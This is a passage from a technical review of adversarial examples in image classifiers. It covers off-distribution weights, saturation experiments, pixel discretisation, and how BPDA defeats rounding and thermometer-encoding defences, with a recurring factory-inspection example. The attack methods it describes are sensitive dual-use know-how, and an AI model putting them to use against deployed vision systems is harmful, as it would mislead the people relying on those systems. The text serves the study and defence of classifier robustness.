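where k′ is the number of active neurons whose output weights oppose the current label. Only the length of this perturbation depends on the image. On the conveyor, a single pattern across the belt could turn any "pass" into "reject" if the attacker made it strong enough, and its negative would do the reverse.

With k′ equal to a quarter of m, the bound is 143 times the network's output at ℓ/d = 0.1 and 48 times at 0.9, again a factor of three. The constants in the bound are very loose. An image of 3,072 values, each of size about 1, has a length of about 55, so at an output of 1 the first bound, 143, exceeds the image's length. Dividing the same output by the slopes above suggests that changes of length about 6.3 and 2.1 would be enough, if the slope stayed constant along the way.

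The proof also requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1) ln(m²d). For images of d = 3,072 values, this limits m, the number of hidden neurons, to at most two when ℓ/d = 0.1 and eight when ℓ/d = 0.9. Melamed and colleagues say the requirement comes from their method of proof. The gradient bound does not need it, and is more useful for networks of ordinary width.

### Shrinking the leftovers

Since the leftover weights keep their starting size, one remedy is to start them smaller. If β is the standard deviation of the starting weights, the gradient outside P is at most β√(2kℓ/m). Reducing β from the usual 1/√d to 1/(d√2) brings this bound below 1/√d. For images with 3,072 values, the weights then start about 78 times smaller, and the bound is below 0.018.

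Another remedy is ℓ2 regularisation, which adds ½λ times the sum of the squared weights to the loss. With a step size of η, each training step multiplies the leftover weights by 1 − ηλ, and nothing in the data counteracts the shrinkage. One of the team's small experiments used η = 0.02 and λ = 0.005. At those values, shrinking the leftover weights 78-fold would take about 44,000 steps.

That experiment used seven points on a diagonal line in a plane. After ordinary training, the boundary between the classes ran close to the points, on either side of the line. It was much further away when the team divided the starting weights by three or added the penalty. A five-layer network behaved the same way, although training changed all its layers. The team also reduced MNIST digits to 32 dimensions, trained three-layer networks on them and attacked 200 images with PGD. Smaller starting weights in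 the first layer made both unrestricted attacks and attacks outside the 32 dimensions harder, but had little effect on attacks confined to those dimensions, which can make one digit look more like another.

The theorems cover two-layer networks in which only the first layer is trained, on data that lie in a flat subspace. Photographs lie only roughly in such a subspace. In CIFAR-10, 216 of the 3,072 directions carry 95% of the variance, but the rest carry 5%, so training changes the weights in those directions too. Melamed and colleagues leave curved sets of images as an open problem.

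Adding layers leaves the frozen weights of a fully connected first layer frozen, since its updates are still multiples of the images, but the bounds no longer follow. Convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, differ more because they apply the same small filters at every position. The weights applied to the belt are also applied to the bracket, so the bracket's texture trains them. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) covers convolutional networks whose weights are still random. It does not establish how much of that vulnerability remains after training.

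### Counting the directions

An earlier explanation, from *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018), is based on the number of off-distribution directions, called the codimension, rather than on starting weights. A robust classifier must be correct everywhere within ε of the data, a region the paper describes as a tube. Clean accuracy depends only on the thin core of the tube, but the tube also extends in every off-distribution direction.

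Their argument also casts doubt on adversarial training, which searches for errors in balls of radius ε around the training images. In one test, each class was a flat square, 20 units on a side, and the two squares lay 2 units apart. Balls of radius 1 around a grid of 450 training points cover both squares completely. But when the squares sit in a 100-dimensional space, the paper's volume formula shows that these balls fill at most 3.5% of the tube of radius 1 around the squares. Networks trained adversarially at ε = 1 still failed against perturbations smaller than 1, and the perturbations needed to fool them shrank as the number of dimensions grew. Using 6,498 training points helped but did not solve the problem.

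A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training point, made no errors on the same data with 450 points. This is because, by Pythagoras' theorem, moving an input by z at right angles to all the data adds |z|² to its squared distance from every training point, so the closest point stays the closest. A classifier trained on these data therefore need not be vulnerable in off-distribution directions.

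On MNIST, a nearest-neighbour classifier kept 78% accuracy on perturbations of size 0.5 that reduced an adversarially trained network to 0%. However, those perturbations were computed against the network, and an attack designed for nearest neighbours did fool the nearest-neighbour classifier. The adversarial examples from that attack began to look like digits of the wrong class, so the attack had moved the images along the data distribution rather than away from it.

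Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also measured the direction of attacks on networks trained to separate two concentric circles. With 500 extra dimensions, 93% of perturbations were within 10 degrees of perpendicular to the circle. This is weak evidence, because almost any random direction in a space that large would be too. They also count the direction straight toward the other class as perpendicular to the circle.

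### Does training create the weakness?

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) argue in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* that training creates a weakness, whereas Melamed and colleagues describe one that training leaves in place. In the dimpled manifold model, the images form a thin sheet in a much larger space. Early in training, the class boundary moves until it almost coincides with the sheet. Later, it develops shallow dimples that pass just below the images of one class and just above those of the other. Because the network's output changes steeply at right angles to the sheet, gentle bends in the boundary are enough to separate the classes, but every image is also a short distance from a wrong label.

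In support, they trained a standard deep network on CIFAR-10 and found that the average distance from test images to the boundary fell quickly in the first few passes through the data, then fluctuated without falling further. Frozen first-layer weights alone would not cause that fall, but the two accounts are compatible. In their three-dimensional demonstration, the sheet lies at a height of 0.5 instead of zero, so gradient descent changes the weights for height, just as it changes those for the overall brightness of the belt.

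They also compared attacks along the sheet with attacks away from it. They approximated the sheet with an autoencoder, a network trained to compress each image to a short code and then reconstruct it. The table gives the mean ℓ2 distance at which PGD changed the label. The last column gives the ratio we would expect if a network were equally sensitive in every direction, which is the square root of the ratio of the image's dimension to the sheet's.

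| Collection | Dimensions: image, sheet | Unrestricted attack | Attack along the sheet | Ratio | Ratio if equally sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784, 16 | 1.01 | 3.68 | 3.6 | 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072, 128 | 0.30 | 1.87 | 6.2 | 4.9 |
| ImageNet | 150,528, 3,584 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 5.7 | 6.5 |

Attacks that avoided the sheet had to move an image only 1% to 3% farther than unrestricted attacks, so off-distribution directions are enough for an attacker. But only the CIFAR-10 network was more sensitive in those directions than it would be if its sensitivity were spread evenly across all directions. Most of the attacker's advantage in these figures comes from the number of off-distribution directions, as Khoury and Hadfield-Menell argued, and not from unusually high sensitivity in each one. The sheet is also a rough approximation of the data. Shamir and colleagues report an average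 distance of 7.9 between a CIFAR-10 image and its reconstruction, about 26 times the length of the perturbations.

### Directions that vary a little

Useless directions are probably not the whole problem, because deleting them has not made networks robust as expected. Researchers have tried this with principal component analysis, which keeps only the directions in which the data vary most. Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability*, explain the failure by extending the term "off-manifold" to directions in which images vary slightly but informatively.

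One example is telling birds from insects. Wing length varies a lot and separates most of them, but large insects overlap with hummingbirds in wing length, and only a beak tells those apart. A classifier that inspects metal brackets could have the same problem if the grain of the metal separated most good parts from bad ones and only a faint crack distinguished the rest.

Gradient descent learns the high-variance feature first. The direction in which the loss curves most sharply limits the step size, and curvature grows with the variance of the data, so the same step makes little progress in a low-variance direction. For logistic regression and two-layer networks without ReLUs, Haldar and colleagues derived training times that grow with the square of the ratio between the features' standard deviations. If the beak feature varies a tenth as much as wing length, learning it takes about 100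 times as many steps. The loss can be close to zero long before then, because few cases depend on the beak. At that point, the boundary separates the training images correctly but passes very close to some of them.

As the variance of a direction shrinks to zero, the training time it needs grows to infinity, which agrees with the finding by Melamed and colleagues that weights along directions with no variance stay frozen. The remedies conflict. A penalty on large weights removes the random initial weights left along a useless direction, but it also holds back the weights along a useful direction with little variance. Haldar and colleagues instead recommend longer training, or second-order methods, which take larger steps where the loss is flatter. Neither can remove the initial weights along a direction with no variance, because the loss has no slope or curvature there.

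Haldar and colleagues found that robust accuracy on MNIST and its clothing counterpart, Fashion-MNIST, kept rising for hundreds of passes after clean accuracy had levelled off, and rose faster with a second-order method. On CIFAR-10, a network scored about 60% at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 after 4,000 passes of ordinary training, against 45.8% for the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. But they measured robustness only with PGD. After thousands of passes, the loss can be so flat around each image that its gradient is too small to guide PGD, even when adversarial examples exist nearby. An attack that doesn't depend on this gradient could lower the 60% a great deal. Networks with batch normalisation, a rescaling step that many modern image networks use, gained no robustness from longer training.

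The three geometric accounts also differ on adversarial training. Haldar and colleagues argue that it works because the perturbations add variation in every direction, which speeds up learning in the neglected directions. Shamir and colleagues think it mainly deepens the dimples. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell expect that when there are many off-distribution directions, it will need far more training images than is realistic.

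### Evidence from deep networks

When a network trained on ordinary photographs is vulnerable, the reason might be that no robust classifier exists. To test this, Richardson and Weiss (2021), in *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, built realistic image datasets for which they could compute the best possible classifier. Even when that classifier was robust, convolutional networks trained on the same images were vulnerable. Support vector machines with a radial kernel, which label an image according to its distances from stored training images, consistently learned a robust classifier from the same data. The same trend appeared on real images.

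That contrast fits the Pythagoras argument. A shift at right angles to all the data multiplies every term in the support vector machine's comparison by the same factor, so the balance between the classes stays the same, apart from the effect of any constant term. The experiment shows that when the data permit robustness, the choice of learning method can determine whether a classifier is robust. It does not show that leftover weights caused the networks to fail.

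In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) searched around each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images for up to 50 mutually perpendicular directions in which the decision boundary was closest. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly from one direction to the next, and the boundary usually stayed close between those directions too. Adversarial examples therefore fill large connected regions around ordinary images. Adversarial training moved the boundary farther from the images and flattened it. These results are consistent with the leftover-weight mechanism but do not test it, because the team did not separate off-distribution directions from the others, and 50 directions could easily lie among the 216 that carry most of the variation in CIFAR-10.

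*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) reports that removing the part of each perturbation that lay in a subspace computed from the network cut the attack's success rate from 28.0% to 9.2%. Removing the part in a random subspace of the same size cut it only to 25.4%. The trained weights therefore determine which off-distribution directions work for an attack, so having many such directions is not enough to explain the attack's success.

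### Making use of the restriction

Adding a holder and a lamp increases ℓ/d. If the classifier is then retrained in the ordinary way, its clean accuracy may well improve because the task is easier, but an attacker with access to the digital file gains directions in which the network's response is partly random. The restriction improves robustness only if the training method or the system uses it.

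Overwriting the top rows with a constant is enough for the belt, because the leftover weights there stay random but an attacker can no longer reach them. A fixed pose cannot be described so simply in pixels, so enforcing it means projecting each input back towards the expected images, which is harder to do reliably. Training can instead shrink the unused weights, or include correctly labelled frames with random patterns on the belt so that the network learns to ignore the patterns. None of these measures stops an attacker from adding or painting out the faint mark that distinguishes a cracked bracket from a sound one, because the classifier has to respond to that mark.

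## Is robustness easier to learn on images with few brightness levels?

Limiting the number of brightness levels restricts the values each pixel can take, whereas a fixed pose or background holds some pixels nearly constant. In a pure black-and-white image, every pixel can vary, but only between two widely separated values. Images of printed text and of parts photographed against a bright backlight come close to this.

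Ding and colleagues tested whether robustness is easier to learn on images with few brightness levels. They altered the brightness values in standard datasets while keeping the subjects recognisable and the labels the same. They then trained new networks on each altered dataset, and attacked and tested them on images altered in the same way. The attacker could change each image by the full budget and did not have to keep to the image's few brightness levels, so the restriction applied only to the data.

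### Pushing photographs towards black and white

For CIFAR-10 they used an operation called saturation. At level p, it replaces each value x, on a scale from 0 to 1, with

$$\hat{x} = \frac{1}{2} + \mathrm{sign}(2x-1)\,\frac{|2x-1|^{2/p}}{2}.$$

The quantity |2x − 1| measures how far the value is from mid-grey. Level 2 leaves the image unchanged, higher levels push every value towards black or white, and level 1 pulls values towards grey. An infinite level turns every value into 0 or 1. The operation treats red, green and blue separately, so this leaves eight possible colours.

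The second column of the table follows a single value that starts at 153 out of 255. The attacks had an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

| Saturation level | A value of 153 becomes | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 133 | 93.8% | 77.5% | 33.0% |
| 2 (original) | 153 | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% |
| 4 | 185 | 93.8% | 80.4% | 64.0% |
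| 8 | 213 | 93.3% | 80.4% | 78.1% |
| 16 | 232 | 92.9% | 79.9% | 79.4% |
| 64 | 249 | 89.6% | 79.5% | 79.3% |
| ∞ | 255 | 80.3% | 80.0% | 79.7% |

Between the original images and level 16, robust accuracy rose by 36 points, while the clean accuracy of the same networks fell by less than 6. (The paper's main text gives 79.7% and 80.0% for level 16, but its full results list those figures for the infinite level.) With ordinary training, clean accuracy fell by only about two points over the same range, so the images were hardly more difficult to recognise. The gap in clean accuracy between ordinary and adversarial training did widen, from about 10 points on the original images to 13 at level 16.

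### Smoothed digits and edge drawings

MNIST digits are already nearly black and white, so the team added grey instead of removing it. They blurred each digit by averaging over small squares of pixels, then kept the brighter of the original and blurred values at each pixel. This leaves the strokes intact and surrounds them with a grey fringe. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, robust accuracy was 98.1% on digits rounded to black and white, 95.1% on the originals, 89.6% after blurring over 5 × 5 squares and 83.1% after 8 × 8. Clean accuracy was at least 97.9% on every version with either kind of training.

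The difference was larger for certified bounds. The method that proved a robust error of at most 3.00% on black-and-white digits could only prove a bound of 37.70% on the original digits, though part of that difference may come from looseness in the method.

Simplifying the images in a dataset can also make them harder to classify but easier to defend. When Ding and colleagues reduced Fashion-MNIST's small grey-scale pictures of clothing to edge drawings, clean accuracy under ordinary training fell from 92.7% to 88.3%, but robust accuracy under adversarial training rose from 65.3% to 86.6%.

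Later results for edges are mixed. Borji (2020), in *Shape Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, trained networks adversarially on edge maps alone and attacked the maps with 40 steps of PGD. On MNIST, at a budget of 64/255, accuracy under attack was 73.9% for the edge networks and 65.8% for networks trained on the images. On CIFAR-10, at 8/255, it was 31.5% for the edge networks and 45.0% for the image networks. Edge maps of such small photographs omit much of what a classifier needs, and the CIFAR-10 edge network was only 53.7% accurate even without an attack.

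### Explanations that fell short

Ding and colleagues tested several possible reasons for these differences. One was that saturation limits the attacker, because a value of 0 or 255 can move in only one direction. Over 3,072 values, this shrinks the set of permitted perturbations by a factor of nearly 2^3,000. When they let PGD push values beyond the normal range, robust accuracy on the fully black-and-white photographs fell only from 79.7% to 79.4%, so this limit explains almost none of the differences.

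Distance between the classes does not fully explain the differences in robust accuracy. Saturation moves images of different classes further apart, and robust accuracy rose with that distance. But the team also lowered the contrast of the original and black-and-white digits until their classes were as close together as those of the blurred digits. At the same distance of 6.85, robust accuracy was 98.5% for the black-and-white digits, 94.9% for the originals and 89.6% for the blurred ones.

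A weakness of this test is that the researchers measured distance in the ℓ2 norm, while the attacks had an ℓ∞ budget. They chose ℓ2 because the ℓ∞ distance between almost any two pictures is close to its maximum. *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 77 papers on how data affect robustness, points out that the field has no standard way to measure the separation of real classes.

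Larger networks did not remove the difference either. On the original CIFAR-10, a network four times as wide was robust on 90.3% of its training images, up from 50.4%, but its robustness on test images fell from 45.5% to 43.2%. It fit the training set but failed to generalise. The gap was much smaller at level 16, where the wide network was robust on 99.9% of training images and 79.4% of test images.

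That suggests a shortage of examples, and robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 variants kept rising as the training set grew. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, found the same on unaltered CIFAR-10 using ℓ2 certificates. Each doubling of the training set added about 5 points, and extra computation helped much less. On MNIST, however, Ding and colleagues saw no further gain after 27,000 images, even for blurred digits, whose robust accuracy was still well below that of black-and-white digits. Black-and-white photographs and black-and-white digits also differed in how much they gained from extra data. Ding and colleagues offered no definitive explanation.

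All of these tests keep the task fixed and change the images. In *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness*, Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio (2021) kept the images fixed and changed the task. They blended MNIST digits half-and-half with CIFAR-10 photographs, then trained some networks to name the digit and others to name the object. Robustness depended on the task as well as on the type of image. They used no adversarial training and attacked only with single-step FGSM, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

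### How many examples robust learning needs

A year before the saturation experiments, *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) compared two artificial problems that are equally easy without an attacker but differ greatly in difficulty when there is one.

In the Gaussian problem, the images of one class scatter around an average image θ and those of the other around −θ, with independent normal noise of standard deviation σ on each of the d values. The length of θ is √d, and σ is at most a constant times d^(1/4). A single labelled example is then enough for a classifier with 99% clean accuracy. For robustness against an ℓ∞ budget of ε, a number of examples proportional to ε²√d is sufficient, and at the largest permitted noise no learning method can manage with fewer than about

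$$n \approx c\,\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}}{\log d},$$

where c is a constant. Ignoring the logarithm, an image with four times as many pixels needs twice as many examples.

The proof constructs an attack that works against every learning method. A few noisy examples give only a rough estimate of θ, and each entry of that estimate is small. The attacker computes the same estimate, subtracts it from images of the first class and adds it to images of the second. If every entry is below ε, the change to each image stays within the budget. Given only the training examples, the two classes now have the same distribution, so any classifier built from those examples is right only half the time.

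In the binary problem, every value is −1 or +1 and matches its class pattern with probability 1/2 + τ. The theorem allows τ to be as small as a constant times d^(−1/4). If that constant were 1, a value in a 3,072-value image would match its class pattern only about 63% of the time. Again, one example is enough for 99% clean accuracy, but linear classifiers need many more for robustness.

This extra requirement disappears if the classifier first applies a threshold, which turns every value of zero or more into +1 and every other value into −1. No change smaller than 1 can make an original value cross zero, so the threshold restores the original image exactly. One example is then enough for 99% robust accuracy at any ℓ∞ budget below 1.

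Experiments on real images followed the same pattern. Schmidt and colleagues replaced the first layer of an MNIST network with fixed threshold filters, and the network then needed significantly fewer training images to reach a given robust accuracy. At a perturbation budget of 0.1, the network with filters nearly matched the best robust accuracy then known, even without adversarial training. The same change made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, whose pixel values are spread over the whole range. *Robust Classification using Robust Feature Augmentation* (2019) reports that rounding MNIST inputs greatly shortened the adversarial training needed for comparable robustness.

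### A gap that the attacker cannot cross

Thresholding also explains much of the result for the saturated photographs. CIFAR-10 values are whole numbers from 0 to 255, so the closest to mid-grey (127.5) are 127 and 128. Saturation moves these to about 96 and 159 at level 8, and to about 64 and 191 at level 16, leaving no values in between. An attacker who can change each value by at most 8 therefore can't move any of them past mid-grey.

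A robust classifier for these images is therefore easy to build. We could round each image to black and white, then pass it to the ordinarily trained network that scored 80.3% at the infinite level. Because rounding gives the same result before and after any permitted attack, this classifier's robust accuracy would be 80.3% at every level from 8 upwards. Adversarial training reached 78.1% to 79.9% at those levels. Its clean accuracy also settled near 80%, which suggests that the networks had learned to ignore the finer shades. An attacker can overwrite those shades, but they still carry information, which is why ordinary training scored 92.9% at level 16.

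The same reasoning explains the puzzle about distance. When Ding and colleagues reduced the contrast of black-and-white digits, the pixel values moved to about 0.1 and 0.9. Both are still 0.4 from mid-grey, so a perturbation of at most 0.3 cannot move them to mid-grey. In the grey fringe of a blurred digit, many pixels are within 0.3 of mid-grey.

Adversarially trained networks do not always learn to round their inputs. Borji's edge maps are purely black and white, so rounding each pixel would have made robust accuracy equal to the clean accuracy of the ordinarily trained edge networks. It would have been 96.4% instead of 73.9% on MNIST, and 49.0% instead of 31.5% on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy would then have been higher on edge maps than on the original images for both datasets.

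Ding and colleagues used attacks that were weak by later standards, with ten steps of PGD on CIFAR-10 and forty on MNIST. Their network for original MNIST digits scored 95.1%, while the strongest attack in the study by Mądry and colleagues reduced a comparable network to 89.3%. But no ℓ∞ attack within the budget can defeat the rounding step on highly saturated images, so better attacks would mostly lower the scores for original and blurred images and widen the gap between those and saturated images. Scores at intermediate saturation levels, such as 64.0% at level 4, are less certain.

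Changing only the images, and not the training or the classifier, may improve robustness very little. Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt CIFAR-10 to contain mainly the features that an adversarially trained network uses, then trained new networks on it with standard training. When *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) repeated this experiment with 100 steps of PGD, the new network had 2.0% robust accuracy at 8/255, compared with 61.6% for the adversarially trained one.

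### When two levels are not enough

Schmidt's binary problem is easy partly because each class has one simple pattern. Prach and Lampert constructed another problem in which nearly all the values are −1 or +1 and robust learning is practically impossible. An arbitrary rule determines the label from those values, and one extra, very small value also reveals the label. An ordinary classifier can classify every example correctly from the small value alone. An attacker can erase that value, so a robust classifier has to use the rule, which it can learn only by training on most of the possible combinations. With 30 values in total, every learning method trained on 8 million examples has below 51% robust accuracy on average, even though a perfectly robust classifier exists.

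The benefit of a gap between brightness levels also depends on the norm. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 prevents the attacker from turning any black pixel white, but a budget that limits only the number of changed pixels allows it. Balkanski, Chase and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Binary Image Recognition Systems*, attacked a network for black-and-white MNIST digits by repeatedly flipping whichever pixel most reduced its confidence in the right answer. For 80% of the digits, flipping at most seven of the 784 pixels was enough to cause an error. Thresholding can't undo these changes because the altered images are still purely black and white.

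This weakness affects the best-known result on MNIST. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) found in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* that the network of Mądry and colleagues did little better than rounding the input and was highly vulnerable to ℓ2 attacks and to attacks on a few pixels. According to *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), rotating a digit by 20 degrees before an ordinary ℓ∞ attack defeated both that network and a rounding classifier.

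Rounding can also make a classifier ignore changes that matter. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) shows digits altered so that people read them as a different number, although no pixel crosses the rounding threshold. After rounding, the altered and original images are identical, so the classifier gives both the original digit's label.

### Grey-scale images

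Removing colour is a much weaker restriction than removing brightness levels, since a grey-scale image can still use all 256 levels. Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, trained CIFAR-10 networks that convert every image to grey before classifying it. With ordinary training, clean accuracy fell from 92.2% to 88.3%, and a standard attack with a budget of 8/255 still reduced robust accuracy to zero. Conversion also gave little protection against an attack that shifts colours. Among networks trained adversarially against that attack, robust accuracy was 45.8% with colour input and 38.9% with grey-scale input.

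Networks trained on colour images also lose accuracy when the colour is removed. In *The Shape of Events* (2026), the clean accuracy of an ordinary ImageNet network fell from 73.9% on the colour test images to 62.5% on grey-scale copies, and that of an adversarially trained network fell from 66.0% to 49.5%. On black-and-white copies, they scored 41.4% and 29.8%. A network for restricted images therefore needs to be trained on images with the same restriction.

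On the conveyor, a backlight behind the bracket would produce a nearly black-and-white silhouette, which would be enough to detect a bent or missing tab but would hide a crack in the surface. To find cracks, the operator needs ordinary photographs, which software could saturate afterwards. An attacker who edits the photograph before saturation has a much easier task than the attacker in Ding and colleagues' experiments, who had to edit the saturated image. At saturation level 16, raising a value in the photograph from 127 to 128 raises the saturated value from 64 to 191.

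## Does reducing the number of colours before classification stop attacks?

Pixel discretisation replaces each pixel with the nearest of a few allowed values before classification. It takes almost no effort to add to an existing classifier, and it applies to every input, including the attacker's. It works well on MNIST digits, but on photographs it does little against an attacker who knows about it. Ding and colleagues did find photographs much easier to defend after saturating them towards black and white. The results differ because the saturation came before the attack, whereas discretisation comes after it.

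### Rounding each value to a few levels

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, argued that images contain many more shades than a classifier needs and that the spare shades give an attacker room to work. Their colour-depth reduction rounds every value to one of k evenly spaced levels. For a value x between 0 and 1, the rounded value is

$$T(x) = \frac{\lfloor (k-1)\,x + 0.5 \rfloor}{k-1}.$$

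With k = 2, every value below 0.5 becomes 0 and every other value becomes 1.

On MNIST, rounding pixel values to two levels lowered clean accuracy only from 99.43% to 99.33% and raised accuracy against a strong ℓ∞ attack from 0% to 100%. The attack failed because most MNIST pixels are too close to black or white for it to push them across the cut-off. Rounding gave no protection on MNIST against an attack that changes a few pixels by a large amount. On CIFAR-10, rounding to 16 levels lowered clean accuracy by less than two points and raised accuracy against one ℓ2 attack from 0% to 84%.

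All these attacks targeted the network without the rounding step. Xu and colleagues warned that an attacker who knew about the rounding could build an image entirely from the values 0.49 and 0.51. A person would see plain grey, but rounding could turn it into any black-and-white picture the attacker chose. They therefore proposed rounding only as part of a detector, which also classifies a smoothed copy of the image and raises an alarm if the network's outputs for the different versions differ too much. The detector caught 98% of successful adversarial examples on MNIST and 85% on CIFAR-10, with about 5% false alarms, but these examples also came from attackers who did not know about the defence.

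He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, then tested an attacker who knew about the colour reduction. They ran an ordinary ℓ2 attack from several random starting points, rounded the image after every step, and kept it if the rounded version fooled the network. This succeeded on every image they tried, with colours reduced to two levels on MNIST and eight on CIFAR-10. But the attacks needed larger changes than before, with the average ℓ2 length rising from 1.38 to 3.86 on MNIST and from 0.214 to 0.945 on CIFAR-10.

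A change of length 3.86 can push about 60 of a digit's 784 pixels from black to just past mid-grey. With eight grey levels instead of two, the length on MNIST was only 1.43, so nearly all of the benefit came from very coarse rounding. He and colleagues also found that the combined detector was not much harder to evade than colour-depth reduction alone.

### Thermometer encoding

In 2018, Buckman and colleagues proposed thermometer encoding, which changes how the network receives the rounded values. It replaces each value with a row of l zeros and ones, in which entry i is 1 if the value exceeds i/l. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The encoding was meant to stop networks from responding almost linearly to small input changes, which lets thousands of tiny changes add up.

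*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* reports that an adversarially trained network with this encoding scored 80% on CIFAR-10 at a budget of about 8/255, against a white-box attack that Buckman and colleagues had designed for encoded inputs. Adversarial images made for a different network reduced the accuracy to 67%. An attacker with full access can use those same images, so the white-box attack must have missed some images that fool the network.

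### How rounding hides gradients, and how BPDA gets round it

PGD uses the gradient of the loss to decide whether to raise or lower each pixel value. When the image is rounded before it reaches the network, a slight change to a value usually has no effect, because the value still rounds to the same level. The gradient with respect to the original image is therefore zero almost everywhere, and undefined at the points where a value jumps to the next level. PGD stays at its random starting point, and the classifier seems robust even if there is a misclassified image well within the perturbation budget.

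*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* introduced backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA, to solve this problem. For a network f behind a rounding step g, the simplest version works as follows:

1. Round the image and run the network on the result, exactly as the deployed system would.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the rounded image.
3. Use that gradient to move the original image, as if the rounding step were not there.
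4. Project the image back into the budget and repeat.

In symbols, the attack uses

$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_z f(z)\Big|_{z = g(x)}.$$

This approximation is reasonable because a rounded image resembles the original, so a change that causes one to be misclassified will often do the same to the other. Each step is somewhat inaccurate, but the errors tend to average out over many steps. The approximation should be used only to calculate gradients. Using a smooth substitute to run the network as well made the attack many times less effective against thermometer encoding, because the attack was then aimed at a different classifier.

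BPDA reduced the thermometer network's accuracy from 50% to 0% without adversarial training, and from 80% to 30% with it. In the same study, adversarial training without the encoding gave 47% accuracy, so the encoding had made the network less robust. The network had been trained against the weaker attack and had learned to resist only that one. BPDA also defeated colour-depth reduction on ImageNet.

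BPDA is a fair test because it runs the real defence at every step, so any adversarial example it finds works against that defence. Failing to find one is weaker evidence of robustness, because the gradients are approximate and an attack using a better approximation might succeed.

### Rounding under a stronger attack

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, used BPDA to test rounding on five image collections. When calculating gradients, they replaced the rounding step with a smooth average of the allowed levels, in which nearer levels have more weight. The table shows results for networks trained on ordinary, unrounded images. (For GTSRB, the team left out very dark pictures.)

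| Collection and training | ℓ∞ budget | Robust accuracy, no rounding | Robust accuracy, 16 levels | Robust accuracy, 2 levels | Clean accuracy, 2 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 0.3 | 0.00% | – | 75.39% | 98.76% |
| MNIST, adversarial | 0.3 | 92.72% | – | 97.32% | 98.18% |
| Fashion-MNIST, ordinary | 0.1 | 0.00% | – | 38.07% | 77.18% |
| Fashion-MNIST, adversarial | 0.1 | 71.53% | – | 66.52% | 82.68% |
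| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 2/255 | 4.20% | 6.72% | 18.05% | 38.30% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 8/255 | 45.50% | 47.11% | 34.30% | 74.59% |
| GTSRB, ordinary | 8/255 | 7.83% | 13.88% | 32.12% | 61.91% |
| GTSRB, adversarial | 8/255 | 74.34% | 75.66% | 55.55% | 68.43% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 1/255 | 27.50% | 30.60% | 24.40% | 50.80% |
| ImageNet, adversarial | 4/255 | 5.20% | 11.80% | 11.90% | 56.20% |

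Many of these figures are not comparable because the attack budgets differ between rows, even within one collection. On ImageNet, the ordinary network appears more robust than the adversarially trained one only because it faced a single attack step of 1/255, while the other faced ten steps and a budget of 4/255. Similarly, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network retrained on images rounded to two levels scored 46.44%, slightly above the 45.50% of the adversarially trained network without rounding, but the attack on the ordinary network had only a quarter of the budget.

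On MNIST, rounding greatly improved accuracy under attack. It also helped the adversarially trained network, but retraining that network on rounded digits brought its accuracy back down to 92.89%. For adversarially trained networks on the other datasets, the largest gain at any number of levels was 1.7 points on CIFAR-10 and, with retraining, 2.3 points on GTSRB. Some of this gain may not be real, because the attack used exact gradients against the networks without rounding but only approximate gradients against those with it. That difference could easily account for a point or two.

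### Why the order matters

In the saturation experiments of Ding and colleagues, the attacker edited an image that already had few brightness levels, whereas a rounding defence reduces the levels after the attacker has edited the photograph.

Suppose one value in a photograph is 0.49 and the attacker can change it by 0.03, which is just under 8/255.

| | Attack after rounding | Attack before rounding |
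|---|---|---|
| Value in the photograph | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| After the first operation | 0 (rounded) | 0.52 (attacked) |
| After the second operation | 0.03 (attacked) | 1 (rounded) |

In the middle column, the change is still only 0.03, and a classifier that rounds its input again recovers the 0 exactly. In the last column, rounding enlarges the attacker's change from 0.03 to 1.

This can affect many pixels at once. If the values of a 32 × 32 colour photograph were spread evenly from 0 to 255, a change of 8 could carry about 192 of its 3,072 values across the cut-off. Flipping all of them would give the network a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of nearly 14, compared with a maximum of 1.74 without rounding. That probably explains why two-level rounding reduced the robust accuracy of the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network by 11 points, since the network had learned to withstand changes of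 8/255 rather than changes from black to white.

Adding levels makes jumps between them smaller but more common. Sixteen levels lie 17 units apart on the 0–255 scale, so a change of 8 can move any value to a neighbouring level unless it starts exactly on a level.

The retrained CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under attack depends heavily on whether the attacker edits the photographs before or after rounding. Its clean accuracy on two-level photographs was 80.38%. If the attacker could edit the photographs only after rounding, a second rounding would undo the edits and preserve that accuracy. When the attacker could edit the original photographs, a budget of just 2/255 reduced accuracy to 46.44%.

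### Codebooks fitted to the data

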